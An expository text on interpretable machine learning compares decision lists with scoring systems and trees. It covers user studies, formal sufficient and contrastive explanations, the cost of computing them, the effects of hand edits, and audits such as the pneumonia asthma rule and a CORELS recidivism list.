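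### Rules or weights?

Scoring systems are the main readable alternative to rules, and experiments have not found that either form is better in general. In one of the larger comparisons, *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six features, over about 27,600 trials. To help them, the researchers fitted surrogate models to the network and showed participants a set of weights, a decision tree or both.

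Weights helped most with wine, where each feature had a fairly steady effect on the answer, and the tree helped most with mushrooms, where a feature's effect depended on the other features. This fits the earlier example of the ten signs, which suited a scoring system much better than a decision list.

People could use the tree while looking at it, but they found it harder to remember than the weights and made worse predictions as a result. A decision list would probably be hard to remember too, since a reader has to recall the order as well as the rules, but the experiment did not test decision lists.

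Preferences also vary with people's jobs. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), professionals compared four ways of writing a model for loans or fraud. One was an equation that multiplied features together, two gave points for features, and one was what the paper calls a directional rule. All four were easy to understand, and 92% to 100% of answers about how a feature affected the prediction were correct. People working in finance and risk preferred the directional rule in 57% of cases and a points model in 29%. AI researchers preferred a points model in 72% of cases and the directional rule in 18%. If the researchers who build models choose the form they find most natural, they may choose the wrong one for the people who use it.

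### One decision or the whole list

A full list of Yarowsky's kind could have thousands of lines. At the rate Lage and colleagues measured, about one extra second per line, checking 2,000 lines by hand would take over half an hour, which is impractical for classifying a sentence. This is only a rough estimate, since it extrapolates far beyond the ten lines behind the measured rate.

A computer can search the list and display the line that fired. A reader can then see in a few seconds that the program chose côte because the previous word was "la". The length of the list hardly matters here, as long as the reader trusts that the computer checked the lines above.

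Length strongly affects how well people understand a list as a whole. Lage and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and Yuan and colleagues judge that lists become daunting beyond about ten rules. Yet participants in Yuan and colleagues' experiment answered questions about 18 rules with high accuracy, because they could look up the answers on the page. The students in Lakkaraju and colleagues' study had far more trouble with fewer rules, because they had to combine them. Ten rules is therefore a reasonable limit for a list that people need to grasp as a whole, but a list they only consult can be longer.

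These limits were found mostly in studies of students and crowd workers who used a model for half an hour or less. A doctor who applied the same ten-rule list every day might memorize it and account for the order of the rules without thinking. None of these experiments followed people long enough to test this.

These studies also provide little evidence about black boxes, since none gave one group a decision list and another group a black box. The nearest evidence is a 2017 experiment on house prices, which Lage and colleagues cite. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others varied both the size of a model and whether people could see inside it. People predicted the model's output more accurately when they could see inside it, but even then they predicted longer models less accurately.

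Nobody can follow a deep neural network's calculations for even one case, so no experiment is needed to show that people understand decision lists better. Whether being able to follow a model helps people notice that it is wrong is a separate question. Lage and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that required no outside knowledge, whereas finding the fault in the pneumonia model required knowing how hospitals treat patients with asthma.

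## Is the rule that fires the reason for the decision?

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva argue that the rule that fired often isn't the reason for the decision, even when a computer displays it. The rule may leave out facts that the decision depended on, or include facts that made no difference. Both faults depend on the rest of the list, so reading the rule more carefully doesn't help.

### What guarantees the answer, and what would change it

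A sufficient reason for a decision is a minimal set of facts about the case that guarantees the same answer whatever the other features are. If any one fact were removed, the guarantee would fail. A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features that would have to change to produce a different answer. A sufficient reason answers the question "why did I get this answer?", and a contrastive reason answers "what would have to change?" A decision can have several of each.

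Ignatiev and Marques-Silva illustrate this with a three-line list. It has five features, x₁ to x₅, each with the value 0, 1 or 2:

1. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, then minus.
2. Else if x₃ is not 1, then plus.
3. Else minus.

When every feature equals 1, line 1 fires and the answer is minus. The two conditions of line 1 are a sufficient reason for that answer, but so is x₃ = 1 alone, even though x₃ doesn't appear in line 1. Only line 2 gives plus, and it can't fire when x₃ is 1.

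For the output to be plus, x₃ must change, and x₁ or x₂ must change too, because otherwise line 1 would still fire. The contrastive reasons are therefore {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}.

Suppose a bank uses this list and minus means refusing a loan. Let x₁ = 1 stand for being unemployed, x₂ = 1 for being in debt and x₃ = 1 for having no guarantor. The bank tells an applicant that the rule about unemployment and debt fired. The applicant finds a job and applies again but is refused, this time under the default rule, because there is still no guarantor. Finding a guarantor but not a job would not have helped either. The bank's explanation was true but a poor guide to what the applicant should do.

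Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. If one of each had no feature in common, someone could change the answer while keeping all the facts that are supposed to guarantee it. A program that has found all the reasons of one type can use this to work out those of the other type.

### Too many conditions, or too few

The next list from Ignatiev and Marques-Silva gives the answer 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or when x₃ and x₄ are both 1:

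| Line | Conditions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | 0 |
| 5 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | 0 |
| 6 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1 | 1 |
| 7 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| Default | none | 1 |

When x₂ is 0 and the other three features are 1, line 6 fires. It has four conditions, but x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 are enough to determine the answer. If x₁ or x₂ changed, line 3 or line 7 would give the same answer.

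The extra conditions come from translating a decision tree into a list branch by branch. The same classifier can be written in three lines: if x₁ and x₂ are 1, then 1; else if x₃ and x₄ are 1, then 1; else 0. There, the rule that fires for this case has only the two conditions that matter, so a better list can remove some of the redundancy.

The opposite fault, a rule with too few conditions to guarantee its answer, comes from the order of the list. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, show it with this list:

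| Line | Conditions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | x₂ = 1, x₄ = 1, x₆ = 1 | 0 |
| 3 | x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | x₄ = 1, x₆ = 1 | 0 |
| 5 | x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0 | 1 |
| 6 | x₆ = 1 | 0 |
| Default | none | 1 |

When x₂, x₄ and x₆ are 1 and the other features are 0, line 2 fires and the answer is 0. But the three conditions of line 2 don't guarantee that answer, because if x₁ and x₃ were both 1, line 1 would fire first. The reason must also include a fact that stops line 1, either x₁ = 0 or x₃ = 0.

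Adding x₃ = 0 makes x₂ unnecessary. If x₂ were 0, line 4 would give the same answer, and line 3 could not fire first because it needs x₃ = 1. So x₃ = 0, x₄ = 1 and x₆ = 1 are a sufficient reason. If x₁ = 0 is added instead, x₂ is still needed because line 3 could otherwise fire, so the reason has four facts. To find the shorter reason, a reader has to check the lines below the one that fired as well as those above it.

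Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a method that a person can use by hand. The person writes down the conditions of the rule that fired. Then, for each earlier rule that gives a different answer, the person adds the fact that the case fails a particular condition, namely the first one it fails in that rule. Earlier rules that give the same answer don't matter. The resulting set of facts always guarantees the answer, but it may contain more facts than necessary.

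On the medical list that Lakkaraju and colleagues printed, line 6 diagnoses depression in patients who are tired. Lines 2 and 4 also diagnose depression, so a tired patient gets that diagnosis as long as lines 1, 3 and 5 don't apply. Suppose the patient is 45 and rarely sees a doctor. Being under 50 rules out line 1 (lung cancer) and line 3 (diabetes), and the rare visits rule out line 5 (diabetes). The reason for the diagnosis is that the patient is tired, is under 50 and rarely sees a doctor, but line 6 mentions only the tiredness. The students who described this kind of list without the earlier rules left out facts like the other two.

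Rules further down Yarowsky's lists have the same problem. In "la cote", the word "la" is the whole reason for choosing côte, since a word that follows "la" can't also follow "du" or "un". In "notre cote ouest", the word "ouest" is only part of the reason for choosing côte, because the list would have chosen côté if "opposition" had appeared nearby. The whole reason is that "notre" comes before, "ouest" comes after and "opposition" is not nearby. In a list of several thousand lines, the reason for a decision near the bottom could include the absence of hundreds of words.

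### Why finding a reason can be hard

Suppose you are planning a dinner for Ann, Ben and Cal. Ann or Ben must come. If Ann comes, Cal must come too. Ben and Cal can't both come. A decision list can check any combination of guests, with one rule for each way of breaking a constraint:

1. If Ann and Ben are both absent, then no.
2. Else if Ann is present and Cal is absent, then no.
3. Else if Ben and Cal are both present, then no.
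4. Else yes.

The list outputs "yes" only if the guests meet every constraint, which happens when Ann and Cal come without Ben, or Ben comes alone. With three people, anyone can check all eight combinations. With 100 people there are about 10³⁰, and determining whether the list can ever output "yes" means determining whether the dinner is possible.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove in this way that deciding whether a list can ever give a certain answer is NP-complete. Satisfiability, the general version of the dinner problem, is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. Any satisfiability problem can be turned into a decision list with one rule per constraint, so a fast method for deciding whether a list can give a certain answer would also solve satisfiability quickly.

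A fast way to find even one sufficient reason would also quickly settle whether the dinner is possible. Suppose a combination breaks the first constraint, so the list returns "no", and we find a sufficient reason for that answer. The reason contains no facts if the dinner is impossible, because the list then returns "no" whoever comes, and at least one fact if the dinner is possible. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) base many of their hardness proofs on this link between explaining a classifier and checking whether it gives every case the same answer.

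Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that the contrastive question, whether any change to the input would alter a list's answer, is also NP-complete.

A computer can quickly find a sufficient reason for a decision tree's answer. It starts with all the facts of the case and drops each one in turn if the rest still guarantee the answer. To check the guarantee, it ignores the branches that contradict the remaining facts and checks whether all the other end points give the same answer. With 50 features and 1,000 end points, this takes 50 passes over at most 1,000 end points. The same procedure works on a decision list, but each check can be as hard as the dinner problem, because whether a line can fire depends on all the lines above it.

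Ordyniak and colleagues conclude that how a model organizes its rules can matter more for explanation than how simple the rules look. But the tree's advantage is relative to its size, and a tree can be much larger than an equivalent list. For example, a list might have 20 rules that each answer "yes" if two features are both 1, with no feature shared between rules and "no" as the default. A tree that gives the same answers needs more than a million leaves, because each pair can fail in two ways, which gives 2^20 combinations.

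Reading a tree doesn't reliably give a sufficient reason either. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) notes that a path through a tree can contain any number of unnecessary conditions, despite Leo Breiman's 2001 remark that trees "rate an A+" for interpretability. In an example from Marques-Silva's *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), six of a small tree's eight paths contain at least one such condition, even though the tree came from an algorithm designed to find the best possible one. For trees, though, a computer can always remove the unnecessary conditions quickly. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for trees.

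### All the reasons for 360 lists

These results are about the worst case, so Ignatiev and Marques-Silva also measured how long real lists take. They split each of 72 data sets into five parts and used CN2, a well-known greedy algorithm, to train a list on each combination of four parts. The resulting 360 lists had between 6 and 2,055 rules.

To find the reasons, they used a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a solution to a set of constraints or proves that none exists. Such solvers can take extremely long in the worst case but are fast on many practical problems. Running on a laptop, the solver had 30 minutes per list to find every sufficient and contrastive reason for every case in the data, and it finished all 360 lists in time.

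Most cases had only one sufficient reason. The average length of a sufficient reason ranged from 1 to 15.8 facts, depending on the data set. Contrastive reasons were much shorter, averaging at most 2.8 features, which helps people who want to know what would have to change. Ordyniak and colleagues give a method that quickly finds the shortest contrastive reason when the rules are short and only a few features have to change.

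In their 2023 paper, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev used the same kind of lists to measure how many unnecessary facts the method for finding reasons by hand includes. On the worst data sets, about half the facts it produced were unnecessary on average. In some individual cases, 80% or more were unnecessary, though many data sets had at least some cases with none. A solver could detect the unnecessary facts in a fraction of a second per case.

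Ignatiev and Marques-Silva left out CORELS and other methods that learn short lists. They said these methods handle only yes-or-no features and produce lists of a couple of rules, too short to be of interest for their work. Their measurements therefore cover the lists for which a computer is most useful, and don't show how much surplus a reader would find in a list of three or four rules.

### Conflicting rules

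Order causes trouble when rules conflict, that is, when two rules with different answers can match the same case. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, looked for such conflicts in decision sets. They prove that if the rule that fires conflicts with no other rule, its conditions guarantee the answer. If the rest of the set also has no conflicts and no rule has redundant conditions, the rule that fires is a sufficient reason, and a reader can copy it as the explanation.

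They then checked the output of four widely used toolkits. In the rule sets that Orange learned, about half of all pairs of rules with different answers conflicted. In Boomer's, 99% did, which is less surprising because Boomer's rules are meant to vote together. A pair counts as conflicting if any logically possible combination of feature values matches both rules, so these figures don't mean that half of all real cases match conflicting rules.

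Orange's sets had almost no redundant conditions, but trees often had them. In 175 of 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, some conditions could be removed without changing any answer, and in those trees they made up a third of all conditions on average. Trees from Interpretable AI, which searches for the best tree instead of building one greedily, had fewer redundant conditions.

Siala and colleagues left out decision lists because of the "intrinsic difficulties with their explanation". Conflicts between rules are a normal part of a list, because an exception has to conflict with the general rule below it. If no two rules conflicted, their order would not matter, and the list would be a decision set. These conflicts keep a list compact, but they also stop its rules from being complete reasons.

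### Does the objection matter in practice?

Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding reasons is computationally manageable when a list has few rules, even if there are many features. For example, ten rules with two yes-or-no conditions each involve at most 20 features, so a computer can try all of the roughly one million combinations of their values. The problem stays hard for long lists, even when no rule has more than three conditions.

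Even in a short list, the rule that fires isn't the whole reason for the decision, as the three-line loan example shows, but a reader can work out the rest by hand. This is easiest in lists like those of Kumar and colleagues, where every rule except the default gives the same answer. Any of those rules guarantees that answer when it fires, though it may contain unnecessary conditions. Only decisions by the default depend on other rules failing.

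In the experiments, solvers handled long lists well. But the reader then depends on a program to explain a model that was supposed to need no explaining, which weakens Yarowsky's claim that the lists are easy to understand. The reader can partly check the program, because a single counterexample disproves a claimed sufficient reason, and anyone can run that counterexample through the list. Confirming that a reason is sufficient is harder, because it means ruling out every counterexample.

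The third reply is that a sufficient reason is only one kind of explanation. In the three-line example, the program never tested x₃, so line 1 shows how it reached its answer. Calling the firing rule "the reason" is harmless for that purpose, but misleading for someone who wants to know whether the answer would stay the same if the input changed. That person needs the sufficient reasons.

A strict guarantee may also be too demanding, because it has to hold for every combination of values, including some that never occur, such as an unemployed person with a high salary, unless someone tells the program to exclude them. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, point out that exact reasons can be too long to be useful, and study shorter ones that make the answer highly probable. In the six-feature list, the three conditions of line 2 lead to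 the answer 0 for three of the four combinations of x₁ and x₃, so they would count as a reason if the required probability were 70%.

Marques-Silva argues that a few extra facts can do harm even in a small model, because people can keep only a few things in mind and unnecessary facts can crowd out the ones that matter. This is stronger than his other argument, that if redundancy were acceptable, listing every feature would be an acceptable explanation too. One unnecessary fact among four is a much smaller burden than 30 among 40. However, the doctors in Kononenko's work found short explanations unconvincing, so experts don't always want the shortest reason.

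Whichever kind of reason a person wants, it is easier to get from a decision list than from a neural network. Marques-Silva reported in 2023 that exact methods worked well for decision lists, trees and even large collections of trees, but still scaled poorly to neural networks. For black boxes, people often use programs such as Anchor, which tests a classifier on many altered cases and reports a rule that is supposed to be sufficient. Researchers used an exact method to check Anchor's rules for one type of tree collection. On four of five data sets, more than 80% of the rules failed to guarantee the answer, compared with 3% on the fifth. Those counts treat every combination of values as possible, and later work that excluded unrealistic combinations found fewer failures.

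## How safe is it to edit a decision list by hand?

Anyone can rewrite a line of a decision list in seconds, which is why Yarowsky rated the lists so highly for editing. It takes longer to work out which cases will then get a different answer, because the effect of an edit can depend on other rules in the list, just as the reason for a decision can depend on rules other than the one that fired.

### Which cases an edit can reach

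An edit never affects a case that a higher line decides. If someone changes line 8, every case that lines 1 to 7 decide keeps its answer, because the computer stops before it gets to line 8. For the remaining cases, the reach depends on the kind of edit:

| Edit | Cases whose answer can change |
|---|---|
| Add a rule | Those that match the new rule and no rule above it |
| Delete a rule | Those the rule decided |
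| Add a condition to a rule | Those the rule decided that fail the new condition |
| Remove a condition from a rule | Those that match the looser rule and that lower lines used to decide |
| Move a rule up | Those that match it and that the rules it passes used to decide |
| Move a rule down | Those it decided that also match a rule it passes |

These are upper limits, because the next rule to match may give the same answer. For example, if line 2 (risk of depression) were deleted from the medical list that Lakkaraju and colleagues printed, line 6 would still give many tired patients a diagnosis of depression.

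A rule added at the top of a decision list decides every case it matches, regardless of the rules below it. A hospital that wants every pregnant patient to see a doctor can put that rule first, and no change further down will undo it. But the rule will also override any better rule that used to decide the same patients. A rule added just above the default affects only the residual data, the cases that no other rule matched. That is the safest place to add a rule, but a rule there can't correct mistakes made by the rules above it.

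A scoring system has no protected cases of this kind, because raising the points for one feature changes the total of everyone who has that feature, however strong the other evidence about them.

### How deleting one rule changes another

Suppose a decision list classifies 1,000 cases as yes or no. Its first rule, P, predicts yes on 100 cases and is right on 90. The next rule, Q, predicts no. It matches 300 cases and would be right on 240 (80%) if applied to all of them. Fifty cases match both rules, and 45 of those are yes.

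| Cases that match | Number | Truly yes | Truly no |
|---|---|---|---|
| P only | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Both P and Q | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Q only | 250 | 15 | 235 |

While P is in place, Q decides only the remaining 250 cases and gets 235 (94%) right. If an editor deletes P, Q decides all 300 cases and its accuracy falls to 80%, although Q itself is unchanged. Q was more accurate before because P handled most of the cases that Q gets wrong.

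The change also affects the 50 cases that only P matched, which now go to the rules below. If those rules all answer no, they get 5 of these cases right, compared with P's 45. The list then loses 80 correct answers, 40 from each group of 50, so its accuracy drops by 8 percentage points.

Swapping P and Q does less harm, because it affects only the 50 cases that match both rules. Q now decides those cases instead of P, and the list gets 5 of them right instead of 45. P is still right on 90% of the 50 cases left to it, so checking its accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

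An editor could protect Q by adding the exception to it, so that it reads "if Q's conditions hold and P's do not, predict no". Q would then be right 94% of the time wherever it stood in the list, but the rule would be longer. An editor who did this for every rule would turn the list into a decision set.

### Strengths from all the data or from what is left

The same problem affects the strengths printed beside the rules. Yarowsky considered calculating a rule's strength either from all the training data (global) or from only the data that reach that rule (residual). P has a strength of ln(90/10) = 2.20. Q has a global strength of ln(240/60) = 1.39 and a residual strength of ln(235/15) = 2.75.

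The global figure stays the same when someone edits the other rules, but it covers 300 cases, and Q decides only 250 of them. The residual figure covers exactly the cases Q decides, but it goes out of date as soon as someone edits a line above Q. Deleting P lowers it to 1.39, so the program would have to recalculate it and the figure for every other line below the edit.

Yarowsky judged residual figures more relevant than global ones but often poorly estimated, because fewer examples remain at each step down the list, and sometimes none. He suggested a weighted average of the two, which with equal weights would give Q a strength of 2.07. In the end he used only global figures. Most of his lines had counts entirely on one side, such as 20 to 0, and removing cases from such a line can't make it favor the other side. Averaging seemed to help in a few cases, but too little to justify the extra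 computation.

His list for "cote" shows how global figures can mislead an editor. Line 12, "cote du", has counts of 156 for côté and 55 for côte. But 62 of the 156 are occurrences of "cote du gouvernement", which line 4 or an earlier line classifies, so at most 94 reach line 12. Some of the 55 don't reach it because line 3 classifies "la cote du Labrador". An editor who changes line 12 because of its counts doesn't know the odds for the cases that reach it.

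Occasionally a line is right on most of the cases it matches but wrong on most of those left after the higher lines have applied. Suppose a line predicts yes and matches 60 yes cases and 40 no cases, but a higher line takes 50 of the yes cases. Of the 50 cases left, 40 are no, so Yarowsky's pruning would delete the line. If an editor later deleted the higher line, the pruned line would be useful again, but it would no longer be in the list.

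Pruning causes a similar problem. He shortened the list by removing specific lines, such as "de que terminara", that a more general line above them made redundant. If an editor later deletes the general line, the specific lines are no longer there to handle their cases.

### Changing a classifier that has no lines

Unlike a decision list, a neural network has no separate rules to edit. Each weight contributes to many answers, so adjusting one by hand would change many of those answers unpredictably. Engineers therefore usually retrain the network on new examples, which can change any of its answers.

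Some methods let people express the change as a rule and alter the training data to match. *FROTE* (2022) describes one that generates extra examples that follow the user's rule, retrains the classifier, and tries to limit the loss of accuracy on other cases. *AIMEE* (2022) introduces IBM's AI Model Explorer and Editor, which also relabels existing examples and shows the user how the new model differs from the old one. In two studies with 23 participants in total, *AIMEE* (2023) found that people interpreted the tool's rules correctly. But the retrained model only learns from examples of the rule, so it may not always follow it. *FROTE* also warns that a model's builder could introduce bias this way, on purpose or by accident, although other people can at least read and review the rule.

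Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and apply the user's rules on top of it, as in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (2022). The changes take effect without retraining, and the original model still handles the cases the rules don't cover. The result resembles a decision list with a black box as its default rule.

Researchers have also edited networks directly. Synced (2021) reported on a method from MIT that changes how an image classifier treats a particular concept without collecting new data. The change also applies to images beyond the examples used for the edit, which makes the method useful. But an editor can't tell in advance which images it will affect, as they could by reading a rule.

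Some other readable models are easier to edit than decision lists. A generalized additive model adds up one curve for each feature, so a doctor can see how the predicted risk rises with age and redraw part of the curve. Editing the curve between ages 80 and 85 changes the predictions for everyone of those ages and nobody else. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool for such edits built with physicians and data scientists. It shows the effect on different groups of people as the user edits, because an edit can leave overall accuracy unchanged while harming a small group. The user can also reverse any edit.

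### Did people's edits help?

Experiments on editing have given mixed results, and most used trees, unordered rules or rules added to a neural network rather than decision lists. The exception is *Editable Machine Learning Models?* (Vojíř and Kliegr, 2020), which describes an editor that lets users add, delete, change and reorder the rules in a decision list, then check the list's accuracy. In early trials, crowd workers mostly just deleted rules, which was the easiest edit. When the researchers required several edits of each kind, the logs suggested that people struggled to connect changes in accuracy with their edits. The editor had no easy way to undo an edit. These were trial runs, so they show where users get stuck but not how often edits help.

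Vojíř and Kliegr also point to a 2015 experiment by Kulesza and others on "explanatory debugging" of a simple Bayesian classifier, in which the program explains each prediction and the user sends back corrections. In *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics* (2019), Yang, Kandogan and colleagues objected that users of such systems still can't change the model's internals, and gave engineers rules they could edit.

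The task was to find sentences in corporate contracts about communication between the parties. Four engineers selected and changed rules that a program had learned. The training contracts came from IBM and the test contracts from other companies. Yang and colleagues scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged sentences that are relevant with the share of relevant sentences that are flagged.

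The best of the four scored 0.55 and the second 0.39, while an older type of neural network scored between 0.36 and 0.44. An engineer of similar experience who wrote rules without the learned ones scored 0.22, and one with more than ten years' experience scored 0.56. Editing therefore helped some people a great deal, but one of the four scored only 0.11. Her rules had scored 0.78 on the training data, a figure the tool displayed as she worked, and she said afterwards that she had not worked on this category before. She may have chosen rules that fitted IBM's contracts rather than contracts in general. Six engineers are too few to tell which outcome is typical.

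Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, tested 43 people on predicting income, house prices and heart disease. They split each data set into two parts with different patterns, trained a neural network on one part, and gave participants a guideline rule derived from the other. One group could only read a decision tree that described the network. Another wrote and edited rules by hand, and a third could also ask the program to improve their rules.

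| Group | Accuracy on the network's original data | Accuracy on the guideline data | Editing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9% | 49.5% | none |
| Edited by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% | 7.2 minutes |
| Edited with the program's help | 69.9% | 75.7% | 3.4 minutes |

Editing by hand lowered performance by 19 points on the original data and raised it by 22 on the guideline data. Whether the edits improved the model depends on which data are more like the cases it will be used on. The gain is also partly due to the study design, since participants started from a rule that the researchers had fitted to the guideline data.

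Participants often knew which features mattered but not which cutoff values to use. One wanted to be told the normal resting blood pressure. They most welcomed the program's help when it adjusted these numbers without changing the rest of the rule. In an earlier round with 14 people, most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic".

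An edit can also be right for one case and wrong for others. In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo had 21 health professionals and students correct a neural network that assesses how well stroke patients move. The participants' rules adjusted the network's output for a particular patient and left its weights unchanged. When the tool previewed only the expected change in performance, results for that patient improved by 11.5%. When it also showed how the patient's recordings would shift relative to others, they improved by 36.4%. But when Lee and Teo applied the edits to other patients, performance rose by only 2.4% in the first condition and fell by 5.1% in the second.

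Someone who adds a rule to a decision list must choose how broad to make it. A rule with narrow conditions fixes the case that prompted it, but a broad rule near the top also applies that fix to people the editor never considered.

### Rules that a language model writes and people correct

In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) present a system in which a language model writes rules and people can correct them in plain English. They tested it on marking personal information in European Court of Human Rights decisions. The rules are search patterns, such as "Mr" or "Mrs" followed by a capitalized word. When two rules match the same text, the higher-priority rule applies, much as in a decision list. On a different task, sorting bank customers' questions, Kumar and colleagues found that CLIPPER made fewer errors than RuleChef.

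The researchers read the learned rules and noticed three faults. For example, the rule for quantities was matching case numbers like 1432/03. They wrote one sentence of feedback on each fault, and the language model revised the rules in 92 seconds. These are the F1 scores before and after, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Type of information | Feedback given? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | yes | 5.7 | 35.6 |
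| Codes, such as case numbers | yes | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| Names of people | yes | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates and times | no | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Demographic facts, such as nationality | no | 40.4 | 37.7 |

Reading the rules helped with quantities but hardly at all with names. The score for demographic facts fell although nobody had criticized those rules. The language model may have altered them anyway, or a revised rule may have started to match text that they used to mark. There was only one round of edits, and scores varied by about 3 points between repeated runs of the whole system, so the small changes could easily have been in the opposite direction.

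Results from the same system are good evidence for testing edits. After writing a first set of rules, the language model tries to fix their mistakes in several rounds. Without a check, these repairs raised the score for types defined by meaning, such as names and organizations, from 7.4 to 38.2, but lowered the score for types with a regular format, such as dates, from 74.2 to 63.2. When the program tested each repair on held-out data and rejected those that failed, both scores rose, to 44.4 and 83.5. The unchecked repairs had fitted the particular mistakes that the model was shown.

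### Checking an edit

Anyone who edits a decision list should rerun it on held-out data after each edit. If they make five edits before testing, they can't tell which one changed the score. Vojíř and Kliegr's crowd workers were in roughly this position.

The test should also list every case whose answer changed, with the old rule, the new rule and the correct answer. Accuracy alone can hide a large change, because an edit that fixes 45 cases and breaks 45 others leaves it unchanged. After the swap of P and Q, this list of changed cases would have 50 entries, few enough to read, and a reader would see that 45 of them had been right before. Similarly, when an engineer adds or drops a condition in a single rule, Yang and colleagues' tool shows examples of the sentences that the rule has gained or lost.

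Someone who knows the subject has to read the list, because a drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that the edit was wrong. If a doctor deleted the asthma rule from a list that predicts deaths from pneumonia, the list would probably do worse on hospital records, which reflect the extra treatment that asthma patients received. Only the predictions for asthma patients would change, and a doctor could recognize those as the ones the edit was meant to change.

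Testing on held-out data can also miss a fault in a rule that rarely fires. RuleChef's faulty rule for quantities matched only two passages in the held-out data and was right on both, and the researchers found the fault by reading the rule. To allow for small samples, the system ranks rules by a cautious estimate of their accuracy. At the usual 95% confidence level, a rule that was right 2 times out of 2 gets an estimate of 34%, and one that was right 95 times out of 100 gets 89%. An editor could use the same estimate to decide where to place a new rule in a decision list.

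No test set can show that an edit is harmless for every possible case, and proving it can be as hard as planning the dinner for 100 guests. If an editor changes the last line of the dinner's decision list from "yes" to "no", the edit changes an answer only if some combination of guests reaches that line, which happens only if the dinner is possible.

An editor who repeatedly tests changes on the same held-out cases and keeps only the changes that score well risks gradually fitting the list to those cases. The editor should therefore set aside another group of cases at the start and test only the finished list on them, once.

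## What can an auditor learn from reading a decision list?

An editor can correct only the faults that someone has found. Finding them is the job of an auditor, who may be a regulator or a doctor at the hospital that plans to use the classifier. The best-known fault found by reading a classifier's rules is that a pneumonia model assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma.

### The asthma rule

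In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for a weighted sum. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project rejected the networks anyway.

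Another program in the project produced readable rules that were less accurate than the networks. One rule predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so the researchers asked them about the rule. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma notice trouble breathing early and get to hospital sooner, and hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, so they died less often than other patients.

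The researchers were sure that the networks had also learned from the same data that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to remove this pattern, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers therefore chose a weighted sum. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

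Reading the rules exposed only part of the problem. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a generalized additive model to pneumonia data from the project, it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana adds heart disease to the list, and suspects that these patients too received faster and more aggressive care. The 1990s rules included nothing about chest pain or heart disease, although the networks had probably learned both patterns. Reading one model is therefore an unreliable way to audit another, even when both learn from the same data.

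A decision list could also endanger asthma patients without mentioning asthma. Suppose its rules admit patients with various warning signs, and the default sends everyone else home. Asthma patients with none of those signs would be sent home. An auditor therefore has to check which patients reach the default, as well as whether each rule makes sense.

The auditor must also know what the classifier is for. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting how many patients will survive will do better with the asthma rule than without it. The same rule is dangerous if a hospital uses it to decide whom to admit.

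### A list that predicts new charges

CORELS, the program that finds the best short list for its training data, produced this list from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If age = 18–20 and sex = male, then yes.
2. Else if age = 21–22 and priors = 2–3, then yes.
3. Else if priors = more than 3, then yes.
4. Else no.

"Priors" are earlier offences, and "yes" predicts that the defendant will be charged with a new crime within two years. In about seven of ten runs on slightly different training data, Angelino and colleagues got this list or a close variant. In the other runs, they got a list with one more rule, for ages 23 to 25. On average, the ten lists were about as accurate as the secret COMPAS scores.

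Every rule except the default predicts "yes", so their order doesn't matter. An auditor can write out the list's answer for every possible defendant:

| Defendant | 0 or 1 prior | 2 or 3 priors | More than 3 priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 18–20 | yes | yes | yes |
| Woman aged 18–20 | no | no | yes |
| Anyone aged 21–22 | no | yes | yes |
| Anyone aged 23 or over | no | no | yes |

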